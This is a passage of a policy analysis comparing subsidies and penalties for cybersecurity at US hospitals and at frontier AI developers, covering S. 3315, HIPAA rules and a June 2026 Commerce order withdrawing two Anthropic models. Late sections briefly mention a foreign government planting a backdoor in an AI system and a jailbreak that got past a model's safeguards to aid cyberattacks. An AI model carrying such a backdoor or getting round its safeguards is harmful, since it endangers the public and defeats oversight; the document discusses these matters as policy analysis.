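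Hardship exceptions can protect a hospital that a penalty would push toward closure. St. Margaret's might have qualified for one, since the bill listed serious disruption of a hospital's Medicare claims as a ground. But an exception does not improve security, a point HHS made when it considered excusing small and rural providers from penetration testing under HIPAA. It decided against this because the providers might then think they could spend less on security, and the resulting gap could attract criminals. It also considered letting them use cheaper substitutes for some controls, but concluded that finding suitable ones might cost just as much.

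An exception would do less harm if it came with help. S. 5218 would have excused a struggling hospital from the penalty for up to five years without requiring it to accept an assessment or fix its most dangerous weakness. HHS could have added such conditions at little cost, and a struggling hospital could afford some of the fixes on Microsoft's list.

Some hospitals could also benefit more from services than from cash. Technology staff at Sky Lakes told Burchfield and colleagues that rural hospitals lack the skills to monitor their increasingly complex systems, and that ready-made managed services would be valuable. They also wanted standard instructions for handling an attack, because each hospital now writes its own. A $400,000 payment does not help much if the nearest qualified specialist lives 200 miles away and does not want to move. New York's health department responded to the same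 difficulty by letting hospitals use an outside contractor as their chief information security officer. Twenty small hospitals that pooled their subsidies would have $8 million, enough to pay a shared team to monitor their networks for several years. The bill would have allowed this but did not encourage it.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies proposed a harsher rule in June 2026, under which CMS would make the performance goals a condition of taking part in Medicare and find grants for hospitals that could not afford to meet them. Few hospitals could survive without Medicare, but the government would be very reluctant to expel the only hospital in a county for missing software updates. A small penalty that Medicare actually collects, such as a 1 percent cut, may therefore influence hospitals more than the threat of expulsion.

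### Attackers who use AI

HHS published its goals in January 2024, when AI systems could help criminals write convincing emails but do little hacking by themselves. A year later, in its HIPAA proposal, HHS warned that criminals were using generative AI to make fraudulent messages more effective, and that hospitals would probably have to invest in AI to defend themselves.

The threat has since grown. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026) reported that on December 5 the FBI warned about AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure, which includes health care.

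The British agency also found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen. That supports the content of HHS's list. Multifactor authentication still stops a thief who has only a password, even if an AI system wrote a convincing email to get it. Staff training probably helps less than it did, because employees can no longer rely on spelling mistakes to spot a fraud.

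Speed is a bigger problem for the 2024 plan. The essential goals include fixing known flaws, but many hospitals are slow to do it. The attackers who hit Lehigh Valley Health Network in 2023 used a known flaw that the network had not yet fixed. If AI agents can find and exploit such flaws within days, a hospital that installs updates once a quarter will be exposed for most of the year. It could still attest in good faith that it has an update process.

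If attacks take less work, criminals may also choose different victims. From 2016 to 2021, attackers hit busy hospitals more often than rural ones, perhaps because a large hospital could pay a larger ransom. A 20-bed hospital may not be worth days of a criminal's time, but it may become worth attacking if software does most of that work. More attacks on small hospitals would strengthen the case for paying them first and raise the expected losses that now seem too low to justify a security program.

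The requirements hold up better today than the order HHS put them in. Many scanners and infusion pumps run on operating systems that no longer receive security updates, so a hospital cannot fix their flaws and has to isolate them from the rest of its network. HHS classed this isolation, known as segmentation, as an enhanced goal. Under the budget request, a hospital could have left such a pump on the same network as its email until October 2030 without losing any Medicare money. Under the HIPAA proposal, it would have had 240 days from the publication of a final rule to separate them.

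## What did Congress and the states do instead?

By early December 2026, Congress had enacted neither the hospital subsidies nor the Medicare penalties. The adopted budget left out the $800 million and $500 million that the Biden administration had requested, and the Trump administration's request for fiscal 2026 included no dedicated cybersecurity money for hospitals, according to Progressive Charlestown (2026), a Rhode Island news blog. Instead, HHS drafted a mandate with no funding, the Senate passed a mandate with grants of unspecified size, and the White House arranged free help that came with no mandate. New York offered its hospitals money and then required them to improve their cybersecurity, though it did not formally link the two.

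| Design | Who pays | Who must comply | When the duty starts | Must money come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital program in the 2024 budget request and S. 5218 | Medicare, $1.3 billion | Hospitals | October 2028 (first penalties) | Yes, for high-need hospitals |
| Warner's bill of March 2024 | Medicare, through advances that providers repay | Providers that want an advance after a cyberattack, and their intermediaries | 2 years after enactment | No, security comes first |
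| New York's hospital rule | Hospitals, with help from $650 million in state technology grants | General hospitals in New York | October 2025 for most duties | No, but the grants did |
| Proposed HIPAA Security Rule | The organizations themselves | All covered entities and business associates | 240 days after a final rule | No |
| S. 3315, June 2026 text | The organizations themselves, with possible federal grants | Covered entities, business associates and other private organizations in health care | 36 months after enactment | No |

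### Warner's bill on emergency payments

Senator Mark Warner introduced the Health Care Cybersecurity Improvement Act on March 22, 2024, a month after the attack on Change Healthcare. When something interrupts a hospital's or doctor's income, Medicare can pay them in advance and recover the money from their later claims. Under Warner's bill, a provider that needed an advance because of a cyberattack could get one only if it met minimum security standards that HHS would write. If the attack hit an intermediary, such as a claims clearinghouse, the intermediary would also have to meet the standards.

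This reversed the order in the budget request. A hospital's only reward for improving its security would have been continued access to a loan it might never need. Economists found an attack rate of about 0.7 percent a year for 2016 to 2021, and at that rate, access to the loan is a weak reason to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The condition on intermediaries would also have worked badly in the attack on Change that prompted the bill. If the standards had required multifactor authentication, which Change's portal lacked, hospitals with good security of their own could have lost their emergency payments. HHS would then have had to refuse money to hospitals that could not pay their nurses during a national crisis. Any administration would have been very unlikely to do that, and hospitals would have known it. The bill expired with that Congress in January 2025.

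### New York's rule

SC Media's *When it comes to solving the ongoing cybersecurity crisis in healthcare* predicted that a divided Congress would not help and that New York would probably set the pattern for hospital security, as California had done for consumer privacy. New York's rule took effect on October 2, 2024. From that day, hospitals had to report serious incidents to the state health department within 72 hours. They had a year to meet the other requirements, such as multifactor authentication.

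New York opened its $650 million in grants in January 2024, 21 months before most of the duties began. Of the designs in the table that a government has put into force, New York's comes closest to a subsidy-first sequence for hospital security. But the grants and the duties were only loosely linked, because hospitals had to apply for the money and those that received none still had to comply.

New York could do this partly because the governor's administration controlled both the rule and the grant money. The state health department wrote the rule, and the legislature had already approved the money. HHS can also write rules by itself, but it needs Congress to fund a new subsidy. Few states seem to have followed New York. Rhode Island, for example, has a cybersecurity strategy but no comparable requirements for its hospitals, as Progressive Charlestown complained in May 2026.

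### The HIPAA proposal

HHS used its own authority to propose its stricter version of the HIPAA Security Rule at the end of 2024, weeks before the Biden administration left office. The proposal was the first update to the rule since 2013, according to the blog AI Shield Daily (2026). It has the shortest schedule of the federal designs in the table and provides no funding. A rural hospital would have eight months to make changes for which the 2024 budget request would have given it at least four and a half years and a subsidy.

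HHS does not appear to have finished the rule by December 2026. AI Shield Daily still called it a proposal in June. In October, *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026), a post by ASPR, the part of HHS that coordinates health-sector security, still described the cybersecurity performance goals as "voluntary." The Senate has also passed a bill ordering HHS to add multifactor authentication and encryption to the same HIPAA rule, which would be largely unnecessary if HHS had already done so.

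### How S. 3315 changed in the Senate

That bill is S. 3315, the Health Care Cybersecurity and Resiliency Act. It came out of a working group that two Republican and two Democratic senators started in 2023, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner and Colleagues Reintroduce Legislation to Strengthen Cybersecurity in Health Care* (2025). Warner has therefore backed three different designs. He reintroduced the bill with the $1.3 billion for hospitals only two weeks before the Senate passed S. 3315, so he may see S. 3315 as a first step.

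Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana introduced S. 3315 in December 2025. The Senate health committee approved a rewritten version 22 to 1 on February 26, 2026, according to Hooper Lundy's *Senate Committee Passes Cybersecurity Bill* (2026). Bill Sponsor's *Health Care Cybersecurity and Resiliency Act of 2026* (2026) reproduces both versions. On June 9, Cassidy offered another full replacement, which appears in the Congressional Record (2026).

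| | December 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 | Substitute, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Covered entities and business associates | The same, plus other non-governmental organizations in the health sector | Same as March |
| Start of the duty | Dates that HHS would choose, allowing "reasonable time" | 36 months after enactment | 36 months after enactment |
| Hospitals that can get grants | Any hospital | Nonprofit hospitals | Nonprofit hospitals |
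| Money authorized for grants | "Such sums as may be necessary," fiscal 2025 to 2030 | "Such sums as may be necessary," fiscal 2026 to 2030 | None mentioned |

The required practices became less specific in later texts. The 2025 text would have required multifactor authentication for access to any system that might contain patients' health information, which would clearly have covered the portal at Change. The later texts would require "minimum risk-based" practices that include multifactor authentication, encryption and monitoring with penetration tests. HHS would decide by regulation how far each practice extends, and could exempt systems it considers low-risk.

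The 2025 authorization in the last row of the table did not guarantee hospitals any money. An authorization only gives Congress permission to spend, and a separate appropriations law has to supply the money. The 2025 wording, "such sums as may be necessary," also set no minimum. Under the June text, HHS "may award grants," and Congress could still fund them. But appropriators would have no authorized amount to cite, and HHS could meet every requirement in the bill without awarding any grants. Under the 2024 budget request, by contrast, the subsidies would have come directly from Medicare's trust fund.

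The *Congressional Record* gives no reason for the deletion. One plausible explanation is that Cassidy wanted to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and senators who worry about spending might object to an open-ended authorization.

The Senate passed the bill around September 30, 2026, without objection from either party (Gatz, 2026, *Senate Unanimously Passes Warner Bill to Harden Health Care Against Cyberattacks*). It probably passed the June substitute. The American Dental Association wrote to the House about the Senate-passed bill on October 22, and Texas Dentists for Medicaid Reform (2026) reports in *ADA urges House committee to tailor cybersecurity bill for small dental practices* that the letter described the same practices as the substitute, in the same section and with the same 36-month period. The March text also has those features, so the letter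 does not show whether the grant authorization is still missing.

### Grants and duties under S. 3315

The grants could last up to three years, and the duty would start three years after the bill became law, regardless of when HHS awarded the first grant. If HHS awarded grants on the day of enactment, hospitals could receive three years of subsidies before the duty began, though no Medicare penalties would follow. If Congress took two years to appropriate money, hospitals would have one year to use it before the duty began, and the duty would begin even if Congress never appropriated any.

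Hospitals could also have little time to prepare for the exact requirements. The bill fixes the date when the new regulations take effect but sets no deadline for HHS to publish them. If HHS took 30 months to write them, hospitals would have six months to comply with the final version, though they could start earlier on the safeguards the bill names.

Many organizations that must comply cannot get a grant. For-profit hospitals and most dental practices are excluded. The dental association objected that its members could face significant requirements without enough financial or technical help. Many rural hospitals may be excluded too, because they belong to local governments and a public hospital is not clearly "a nonprofit hospital," although HHS might treat it as one. The 2025 text avoided this question because it included any hospital.

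The grant section has some sensible features. A hospital could spend the money on hiring security staff or contracting with an outside company, and would have to explain in its application how it would continue the work after the grant ended. HHS could consider need when choosing recipients. It would also have to publish guidance for rural providers within a year, including advice on hiring a part-time security chief and sharing technology management with other hospitals in the region. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would study how rural providers had used the guidance. But its report is due three years after enactment, just as the duty begins, which is too late to change the schedule.

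S. 3315 also contains a small reward for acting early. HHS can already take an organization's "recognized security practices" into account when it sets HIPAA fines. The bill would give HHS one year to write regulations on which practices count and how much they help. *Senate Advances Bipartisan Health Care Cybersecurity Reform*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell, calls this a formalized safe harbor that could reduce penalties. A hospital that adopted the practices in the second year would get some legal protection before it had to adopt them.

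### Why the hospital association supports the bill

In 2024, the American Hospital Association opposed both mandates and penalties, and it repeated its objections after a ransomware attack on the hospital chain Ascension that May, as ArcaMax's *Experts* reported. In 2026, it backed a bill that would require every hospital in the country to use multifactor authentication and conduct penetration testing.

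The association praised the bill for including grants to help with the new measures, Greig reported. If the Senate passed the June text, the bill did not specify an amount for those grants.

The penalties are probably a bigger reason. S. 3315 doesn't change Medicare payments. HHS would enforce the new duties through HIPAA, usually by investigating an organization after a breach, and could be lenient with those in "extraordinary circumstances." In 2024, HHS collected only about $12,000 from breach cases for each large breach reported that year. If a hospital has a 0.7 percent chance of a ransomware attack each year, its expected annual fine is about $80.

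This estimate is certainly too low. Attacks have become more common since 2021, hospitals suffer other kinds of breaches, and a specific rule would make violations easier to prove. But even an expected fine a hundred times higher would be about $8,000 a year. Under S. 5218, a hospital with $50 million in Medicare base payments would eventually have lost $1 million a year.

The bill also partly addresses the association's complaint about vendors. It covers business associates and "non-governmental entities" in the health sector, which could include software companies that HIPAA does not cover today. The association still wants Congress to make clear that third parties handling health information would face the same standards as hospitals. This concern is reasonable, because the bill tells HHS to bind these companies through HIPAA regulations, and a company outside HIPAA might challenge that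 in court.

Finally, HHS could still finalize its HIPAA proposal, which would give hospitals about eight months to comply and no grants. A law that allows 36 months may be better for the association's members, though the association has not given this as a reason.

### The bill in the House

The House Energy and Commerce Committee was reviewing S. 3315 in late October. Republican and Democratic House leaders did not answer Greig's questions about the bill. The committee has announced a hearing, titled *Health Hearing*, on proposals to change Medicare payments and strengthen health care cybersecurity, but the House does not appear to have voted on S. 3315.

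This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then expires. If the president signed S. 3315 in December 2026, its duties would start in December 2029, 14 months after the first Medicare penalties would have started under the 2024 budget request. If S. 3315 expires, the senators will have to start again, although it should be easier to revive than S. 5218 because it passed the Senate without objection.

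### Free help for rural hospitals

The Trump administration has focused on offering help. An executive order of June 2, 2026, calls for extending cybersecurity tools and services to critical infrastructure operators, according to ASPR. On October 26, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross launched Project Lifeline 250 in South Carolina. Companies including Microsoft, Cisco and Zscaler will provide rural hospitals with free services for six months (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina*).

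The program aims to defend hospitals' networks, supply backup devices after an attack so that hospitals can keep providing critical care, and find and replace risky old devices. The last two aims are unusually practical. Backup devices could protect patients when every other defense has failed. HHS's essential goals would not have required hospitals to replace scanners and pumps that no longer receive security updates.

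The program is much smaller than the 2024 plan. It covers one state for six months, ending in late April 2027. *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals* (Geller, 2026) describes it as a pilot that could provide lessons for the rest of the country. It will also evaluate technology for use nationwide, according to *South Carolina's rural hospitals receive free cyber support under pilot program* (Muoio, 2026). But the White House hasn't explained what will happen to the hospitals afterwards, Starks reports, and it has so far announced such partnerships only with Republican-led states. Once the pilot ends, hospitals may have to pay for the help or go without it, as with Microsoft's free year of security software, and no one will penalize them for going without.

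### The $50 billion rural health fund

The federal government is also giving states far more money than the hospital plan proposed, for much broader purposes. Congress created the Rural Health Transformation Program in the tax and spending law of July 2025, which also cut Medicaid. The program gives states $50 billion over five years, and 2.6 percent of that would pay for the $1.3 billion hospital plan. States can spend the money on hardware, software and technical help that improve cybersecurity, among many other things, but the law reserves none of it for cybersecurity.

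Security has to compete with more visible needs, and a state that wants to keep its clinics open may not put security first. Maine hoped to use part of its $190 million to help hospitals and clinics treat uninsured patients with low incomes, but federal officials refused, according to *Backed by Threat of Clawbacks, Feds Wield Tight Grip* (Tribble and Zionts, 2026).

The fund also shows that CMS is willing to attach conditions to a subsidy. Tribble and Zionts write that the agency pushes states toward particular policies and threatens to take money back if they break their promises. HHS proposed a similar bargain in 2024, but with hospitals rather than states, and to improve security. Every state wanted a share of the fund, so Congress missed a good opportunity to require each one to bring its rural hospitals up to the essential goals in return.

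### Keeping the money and the mandate together

In hospital security, the federal money disappeared first. The usual worry about putting subsidies before penalties is the opposite, that the government will pay the subsidy and then lose the will to penalize anyone. Dropping the money first makes sense if legislators care mainly about what a policy costs now. An $800 million payment adds to federal spending as soon as Medicare makes it, while a duty that starts in three years costs the federal budget almost nothing, and hospitals will bear the expense after the next election.

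The division of work among congressional committees also separated the subsidy from the penalty. The Senate Finance Committee, which Wyden chaired in 2024, oversees Medicare, so his bill could use Medicare's trust fund for the subsidy and its payment rates for the penalty. S. 3315 went through the health committee, which oversees public health grants and much of health privacy law. The tools most readily available to that committee were a HIPAA mandate and a grant program that depends on later appropriations. S. 3315 had weaker versions of both the subsidy and the penalty than Wyden's bill, and it passed the Senate without objection.

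Congress could tie the security requirements to the subsidy. S. 3315 could, for example, make the requirements take effect 24 months after HHS pays the first grants, so that hospitals would never face an unfunded mandate. But a later Congress could then cancel the mandate by not funding the grants, and a hospital lobby that disliked the requirements would have a reason to oppose its own subsidy. Compared with a fixed date, this would shift the risk that Congress will not pay from hospitals, which would otherwise have to comply without the money, to patients, whose hospitals might never have to comply.

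## Do frontier AI developers need the money, and what could be withheld from them?

The leading AI companies can pay for basic security themselves, as UnitedHealth, the owner of Change Healthcare, could have. They are less likely to pay for defenses against foreign governments, which cost far more and mostly protect other people. The penalty in the hospital plan is harder to copy than the subsidy. Medicare can influence a hospital with a 1 percent cut because it pays for so much of the hospital's work, while the US government buys only a small share of what AI companies sell.

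### What the companies earn and lose

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). The table compares both companies with UnitedHealth and the rural general hospital from the earlier examples.

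| Organization | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rural general hospital (example) | $200 million a year | $3 million surplus a year |
| UnitedHealth, 2024 | $400.3 billion | $14.4 billion profit |
| OpenAI, late 2026 | About $50 billion a year | $13.5 billion operating loss in one quarter |
| Anthropic, 2026 | $17 billion in the third quarter | $80.7 billion net loss, apparently in the first half |

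*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, taken from the filing that Anthropic made before selling shares to the public. That figure is a poor guide to what the company can afford. Landymore writes that OpenAI's operating loss in a single quarter was larger than all of Anthropic's operating losses since its founding. Most of Anthropic's net loss must therefore have come from something other than running the business. The most likely cause is accounting, because a company whose value rises may have to record a loss on securities that investors can convert into its shares.

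At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in about $185 million a day. Two days of that would exceed UnitedHealth's yearly security budget of about $300 million, and a week would roughly cover the $1.3 billion hospital plan.

A rural hospital that keeps losing money has to cut services or close, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have spent more than they earned and investors have covered the difference. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November share sale. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD, some of which also supply Anthropic's computing power, agreed to put in $26 billion between them, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*.

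Both companies have less freedom to spend than these figures suggest. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in spending commitments, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. A week earlier, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) put the commitments at $441 billion, which would still be more than six years of revenue. OpenAI's revenue is 20 percent below what the company had hoped for, and it has struggled to close a $20 billion funding round. A company whose investors want savings may be tempted to cut security, because weaker defenses do not show up in the accounts until someone breaks in.

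### Why a rich company may still spend too little

RAND, a research organization, grades AI developers on a scale of five security levels, by how strong an attacker they can keep from stealing their model weights. Level 5 is meant to stop the most capable foreign governments.

Suppose that reaching a high level of security costs a developer $5 billion a year, including the cost of slower research, and cuts the yearly chance of theft by a foreign government from 20 percent to 5 percent. Suppose also that a theft would cost the developer $15 billion in lost business and other people $50 billion. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

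- The developer's expected gain is 15 percent of $15 billion, or $2.25 billion a year. That is less than half the cost.
- The expected gain to everyone, including the developer, is 15 percent of $65 billion, or $9.75 billion a year. That is almost twice the cost.

The developer in this example might easily afford the $5 billion, but spending it would leave its shareholders $2.75 billion a year worse off. Either a subsidy or an expected penalty of that size would change the decision, but the penalty would cost taxpayers nothing. The harm to outsiders is therefore a good reason for the government to act, but it doesn't determine who should pay.

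Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, gives an example of such harm in an essay for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. A foreign government might plant a backdoor, a hidden means of control, in an American AI system and save it for a war. The backdoor would not reduce the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer would have little commercial reason to look for it.

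Nevo also argues that competition discourages investment in security, because a developer that invests heavily while its rivals don't puts itself at a disadvantage. Part of the disadvantage is slower research. Each experiment takes longer to set up if the weights sit on computers with no outside connection, or if researchers can reach them only through a restricted interface. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), cites former employees of AI companies who described a lax approach to safety and security, driven by a desire not to slow down.

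A mandate would remove much of this disadvantage among American companies, since it would bind all of them. It would not bind developers in China, and Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements could give foreign competitors an advantage. This is probably the best argument for paying rich companies. If the government wants them to be both secure and fast, it can cover some of the cost. But money can't fully make up for lost time. Even if a developer used a subsidy to hire more engineers and buy more computers, its researchers would still have to wait for approval to access the weights.

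The RAND report also presents the case against government involvement, which is that the companies already want to protect their intellectual property, several have published security commitments, and many have the money and expertise to carry them out without help. This case is fairly convincing for attacks by ordinary criminals, because the weights are valuable to the developer and the defenses are affordable. It is much weaker for attacks by governments, where the developer would pay more for protection and bear a smaller share of the harm.

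### Paying for tools that do not exist yet

AI developers can't buy Level 5 security from anyone, whereas a hospital with $400,000 could buy multifactor authentication the same week. In another proposal, the Institute for Progress observes that AI developers have resisted higher security requirements, often because the necessary tools and practices don't exist, and that there are too few top specialists for each company to invent them separately. If the government divided a subsidy among five developers, they might spend it on five versions of the same research and bid up the salaries of the same few specialists.

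*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's finding that it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing model weights without government help. Intelligence agencies know how foreign governments break in, and a private company can't legally spy on those governments to find out.

Nevo therefore proposes that the government pay for the tools and buildings. The program would last two to three years and cover hardware, software, staff, facilities and day-to-day security operations. For example, the defense research agency DARPA would develop ways to replace insecure pieces of software with safer ones without breaking the programs that use them. The government would also build highly secure data centers in stages:

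1. Agencies would study whether a Level 5 data center is feasible and whether they could convert existing buildings.
2. They would build small pilot facilities that run finished models but do not train new ones.
3. The Defense or Energy Department would lead construction of full-scale facilities, which the government would own and operate in partnership with companies.

The last stage would cost "tens of billions" of dollars, at least 15 times as much as the hospital plan. That would be much less daunting for the industry as a whole, since $30 billion is about 3 percent of the spending commitments that The Straits Times reported for Anthropic alone. The main obstacle is therefore probably that no single company wants to pay for it.

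This is the closest published proposal to a subsidy-first sequence for AI security. The government would pay first, and companies could adopt the results later. But Nevo leaves open whether adoption would be "required, incentivized, or undertaken voluntarily," and sets no date for deciding. He presents this as a strength, because the government would have the defenses ready without slowing anyone down in the meantime. But without a decision or a date, companies would have no penalty to prepare for, whereas a hospital in 2024 could have read in the budget request that the Medicare cuts would start in October 2028.

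Other proposals would fund the government itself. In a 2026 list of recommendations, the Institute for Progress asks defense, intelligence and standards agencies to agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models. It puts the cost at $155 million to $275 million for set-up, then $67 million to $155 million a year. The expanded center would have its own secure computers, but developers would get no money for theirs.

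None of these proposals appears to draw on the hospital plan. Mitch and colleagues use health care as a case study, but they examine HIPAA, which imposes requirements without subsidizing compliance. The comparison between hospital subsidies and AI security is therefore new, and neither hospital regulators nor AI security specialists seem to have tested it.

### Who would be the high-need hospitals?

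HHS reserved its first $800 million for hospitals likely to be poor or hard to replace. If the government did the same for AI, OpenAI and Anthropic would not qualify. The money would have to go to organizations that are short of cash and whose failure could expose a frontier model.

Smaller developers are the obvious candidates for a subsidy. The RAND report finds that security rules for defense contractors have discouraged small firms, especially start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, because they lack security teams and the costs continue every year. A strict AI security mandate without financial help could also discourage small developers and leave the field to the richest companies. But most small AI companies build products on other companies' models and have no weights that a foreign government would want to steal. Companies that publish their weights don't need to protect them from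 theft either, although someone could still tamper with the weights before release. The subsidy should go only to small developers that train powerful models and keep the weights private, and there may be very few of them.

University labs are even less like frontier developers, since few could afford the computing power to train a leading model. They would matter if a developer gave them its weights for research, but the developer could instead run the experiments on its own computers for much less than the cost of securing a campus.

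Data center operators fit better. A model's weights have to be on the computers that run it, and those computers often belong to a company other than the developer. Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic, can pay for their own security. But the Milwaukee Sun reports that investors worry rising interest rates could make debt unaffordable for several data center developers and "neoclouds," newer companies that rent out computing power for AI. A neocloud struggling with its debt might hold a copy of a frontier model and have little to spend on guards or intrusion detection. It would resemble the small software company that runs the records of hundreds of hospitals, a company S. 5218 would have regulated but not paid.

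Software suppliers may need help most. Nevo notes that a leading AI company's code can run to billions of lines, and some of it comes from outside the company. A widely used open-source component may depend on a few volunteers, who earn nothing from the AI companies that use it and can't pay a fine. For them, a subsidy alone makes more sense than a subsidy followed by a penalty. The government or the AI companies could pay someone to check and repair the component, which would benefit every user.

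The law could also hold frontier developers responsible for their weights wherever they are stored. A developer would then have to choose a secure data center or pay to improve a weak one, which would strengthen security at neoclouds without public money. This would work less well for open-source components, because each AI company would prefer that another pay for the repairs.

### Federal contracts

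Medicare base payments make up a quarter of the example hospital's revenue. Federal contracts almost certainly make up a much smaller share of an AI company's revenue. Nevo's essay puts the value of AI-related federal contracts at up to $4.6 billion in August 2023. That total covers the whole industry and has probably grown since, but even if OpenAI and Anthropic had received all of it, it would equal only about 4 percent of their combined revenue today. A 1 percent cut, the same as the largest cut to base payments in the hospital plan, would then cost the two companies a total of $46 million.

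The government could cancel contracts instead of trimming them, as it has already done to Anthropic over a different issue. Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* reports that the Pentagon ended an agreement with Anthropic after the company refused to let its products be used for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. In March 2026, the Pentagon also declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk," which the company challenged in court. Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute, but losing the Pentagon as a customer did not cripple it, since its third-quarter revenue was still 12 times as high as a year earlier.

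Mitch and colleagues point out that companies can also give up classified work if the security rules are too burdensome and they don't depend on government contracts. Security conditions in contracts are still worth having because they protect the government's own data and give companies a standard to copy, but they can't pressure companies the way a Medicare penalty pressures hospitals.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

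The Commerce Department has far more leverage. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary framework for frontier models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce ordering it to cut off access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those living in the US and Anthropic's own employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

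The two sides disagreed about why this was necessary. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only minor software flaws that the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The dispute was about customers misusing the models, and nobody had accused Anthropic of failing to protect its weights from thieves.

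On June 26, Commerce let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of trusted partners use Mythos again, Tech Policy Press reported. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that access returned on July 1. Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus.

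The cost to Anthropic is not public, but if a withdrawn model brought in a fifth of the company's revenue and its users did not switch to another Anthropic model, the company would lose about $37 million a day at its third-quarter revenue rate. Under S. 5218, the example hospital would have lost at most $1 million in a year.

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on the day Commerce eased the controls, it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Commerce never had to send OpenAI a letter. The administration approved a broad release in early July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Hospitals doubted for years that Medicare would carry out its threats, but after June 2026 no American AI developer could assume that the government was bluffing.

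### Is the lever lawful, and would it improve security?

Commerce probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations. Officials can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a rule. Just Security, a legal site, notes that the power already existed, but no one had used it so broadly. Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

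The main legal question is whether answering a prompt counts as an export, which a Harvard Law Review blog essay calls unsettled. When a customer in Paris uses Fable, the weights stay on a server and only the answer crosses the border. Rozenshtein writes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover it. But the regulations define controlled technology broadly enough that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might qualify. Rozenshtein concludes that the legal basis is plausible and the facts are unclear.

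A second objection is that the government acted without standards. It reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and the defense secretary publicly celebrated the order against a company he was already in a dispute with. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, objects that the president can now decide, without clear authority from Congress, which models reach the public, and could use that power to reward friends or punish critics. It accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that month that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but with protections against favoritism.

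Arbitrariness would also make the penalty less effective. The earlier rule for hospitals assumed that a hospital avoids the penalty by complying. If a company might suffer the penalty anyway, its reason to comply is

(p₁ − p₂) × F

where p₁ is the chance of a penalty if it ignores the requirement, p₂ is the chance if it complies, and F is the size of the penalty. Suppose F is $1 billion. If the chance falls from 50 percent to 5 percent, the company gains $450 million on average by complying. If officials punish companies they dislike and the chance falls only to 40 percent, it gains $100 million. It might then get better protection by spending the money on lobbyists than on security.

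A company also can't comply with rules it has never seen. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare (Conner, 2026), listed which models the framework covers and who can read it among the questions still unanswered. A grace period gives companies time to prepare only if they know what is required and when the penalty starts.

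The third problem is that using the lever hurts the US. A tech industry source told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that customers abroad would find it harder to commit to American AI if Washington could switch it off. The order lasted 18 days. Using the lever is like expelling a county's only hospital from Medicare, in that the government can do it but can't bear the consequences for long. A company that expects officials to give up within weeks may wait.

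Commerce could use export law more narrowly and predictably. A developer that wants to run a model in a foreign data center normally has to send the weights there, and Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls. Commerce could publish a security standard for such transfers, give developers two years to meet it, and then refuse licenses to those that did not. It would first have to restore a general control on weights, because the Trump administration rescinded the Biden-era rule that created one. It would also need an exception for foreign employees, or developers would lose some of the people who maintain their defenses.

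Withholding favors would be a milder penalty. Companies selected for the administration's AI export program get faster license reviews, priority for federal credit and diplomatic help in selling abroad. Denying a developer these benefits would cost it some foreign sales but would not cut off its existing customers, so officials could do it without causing a crisis.

### Testing, intelligence and legal protection

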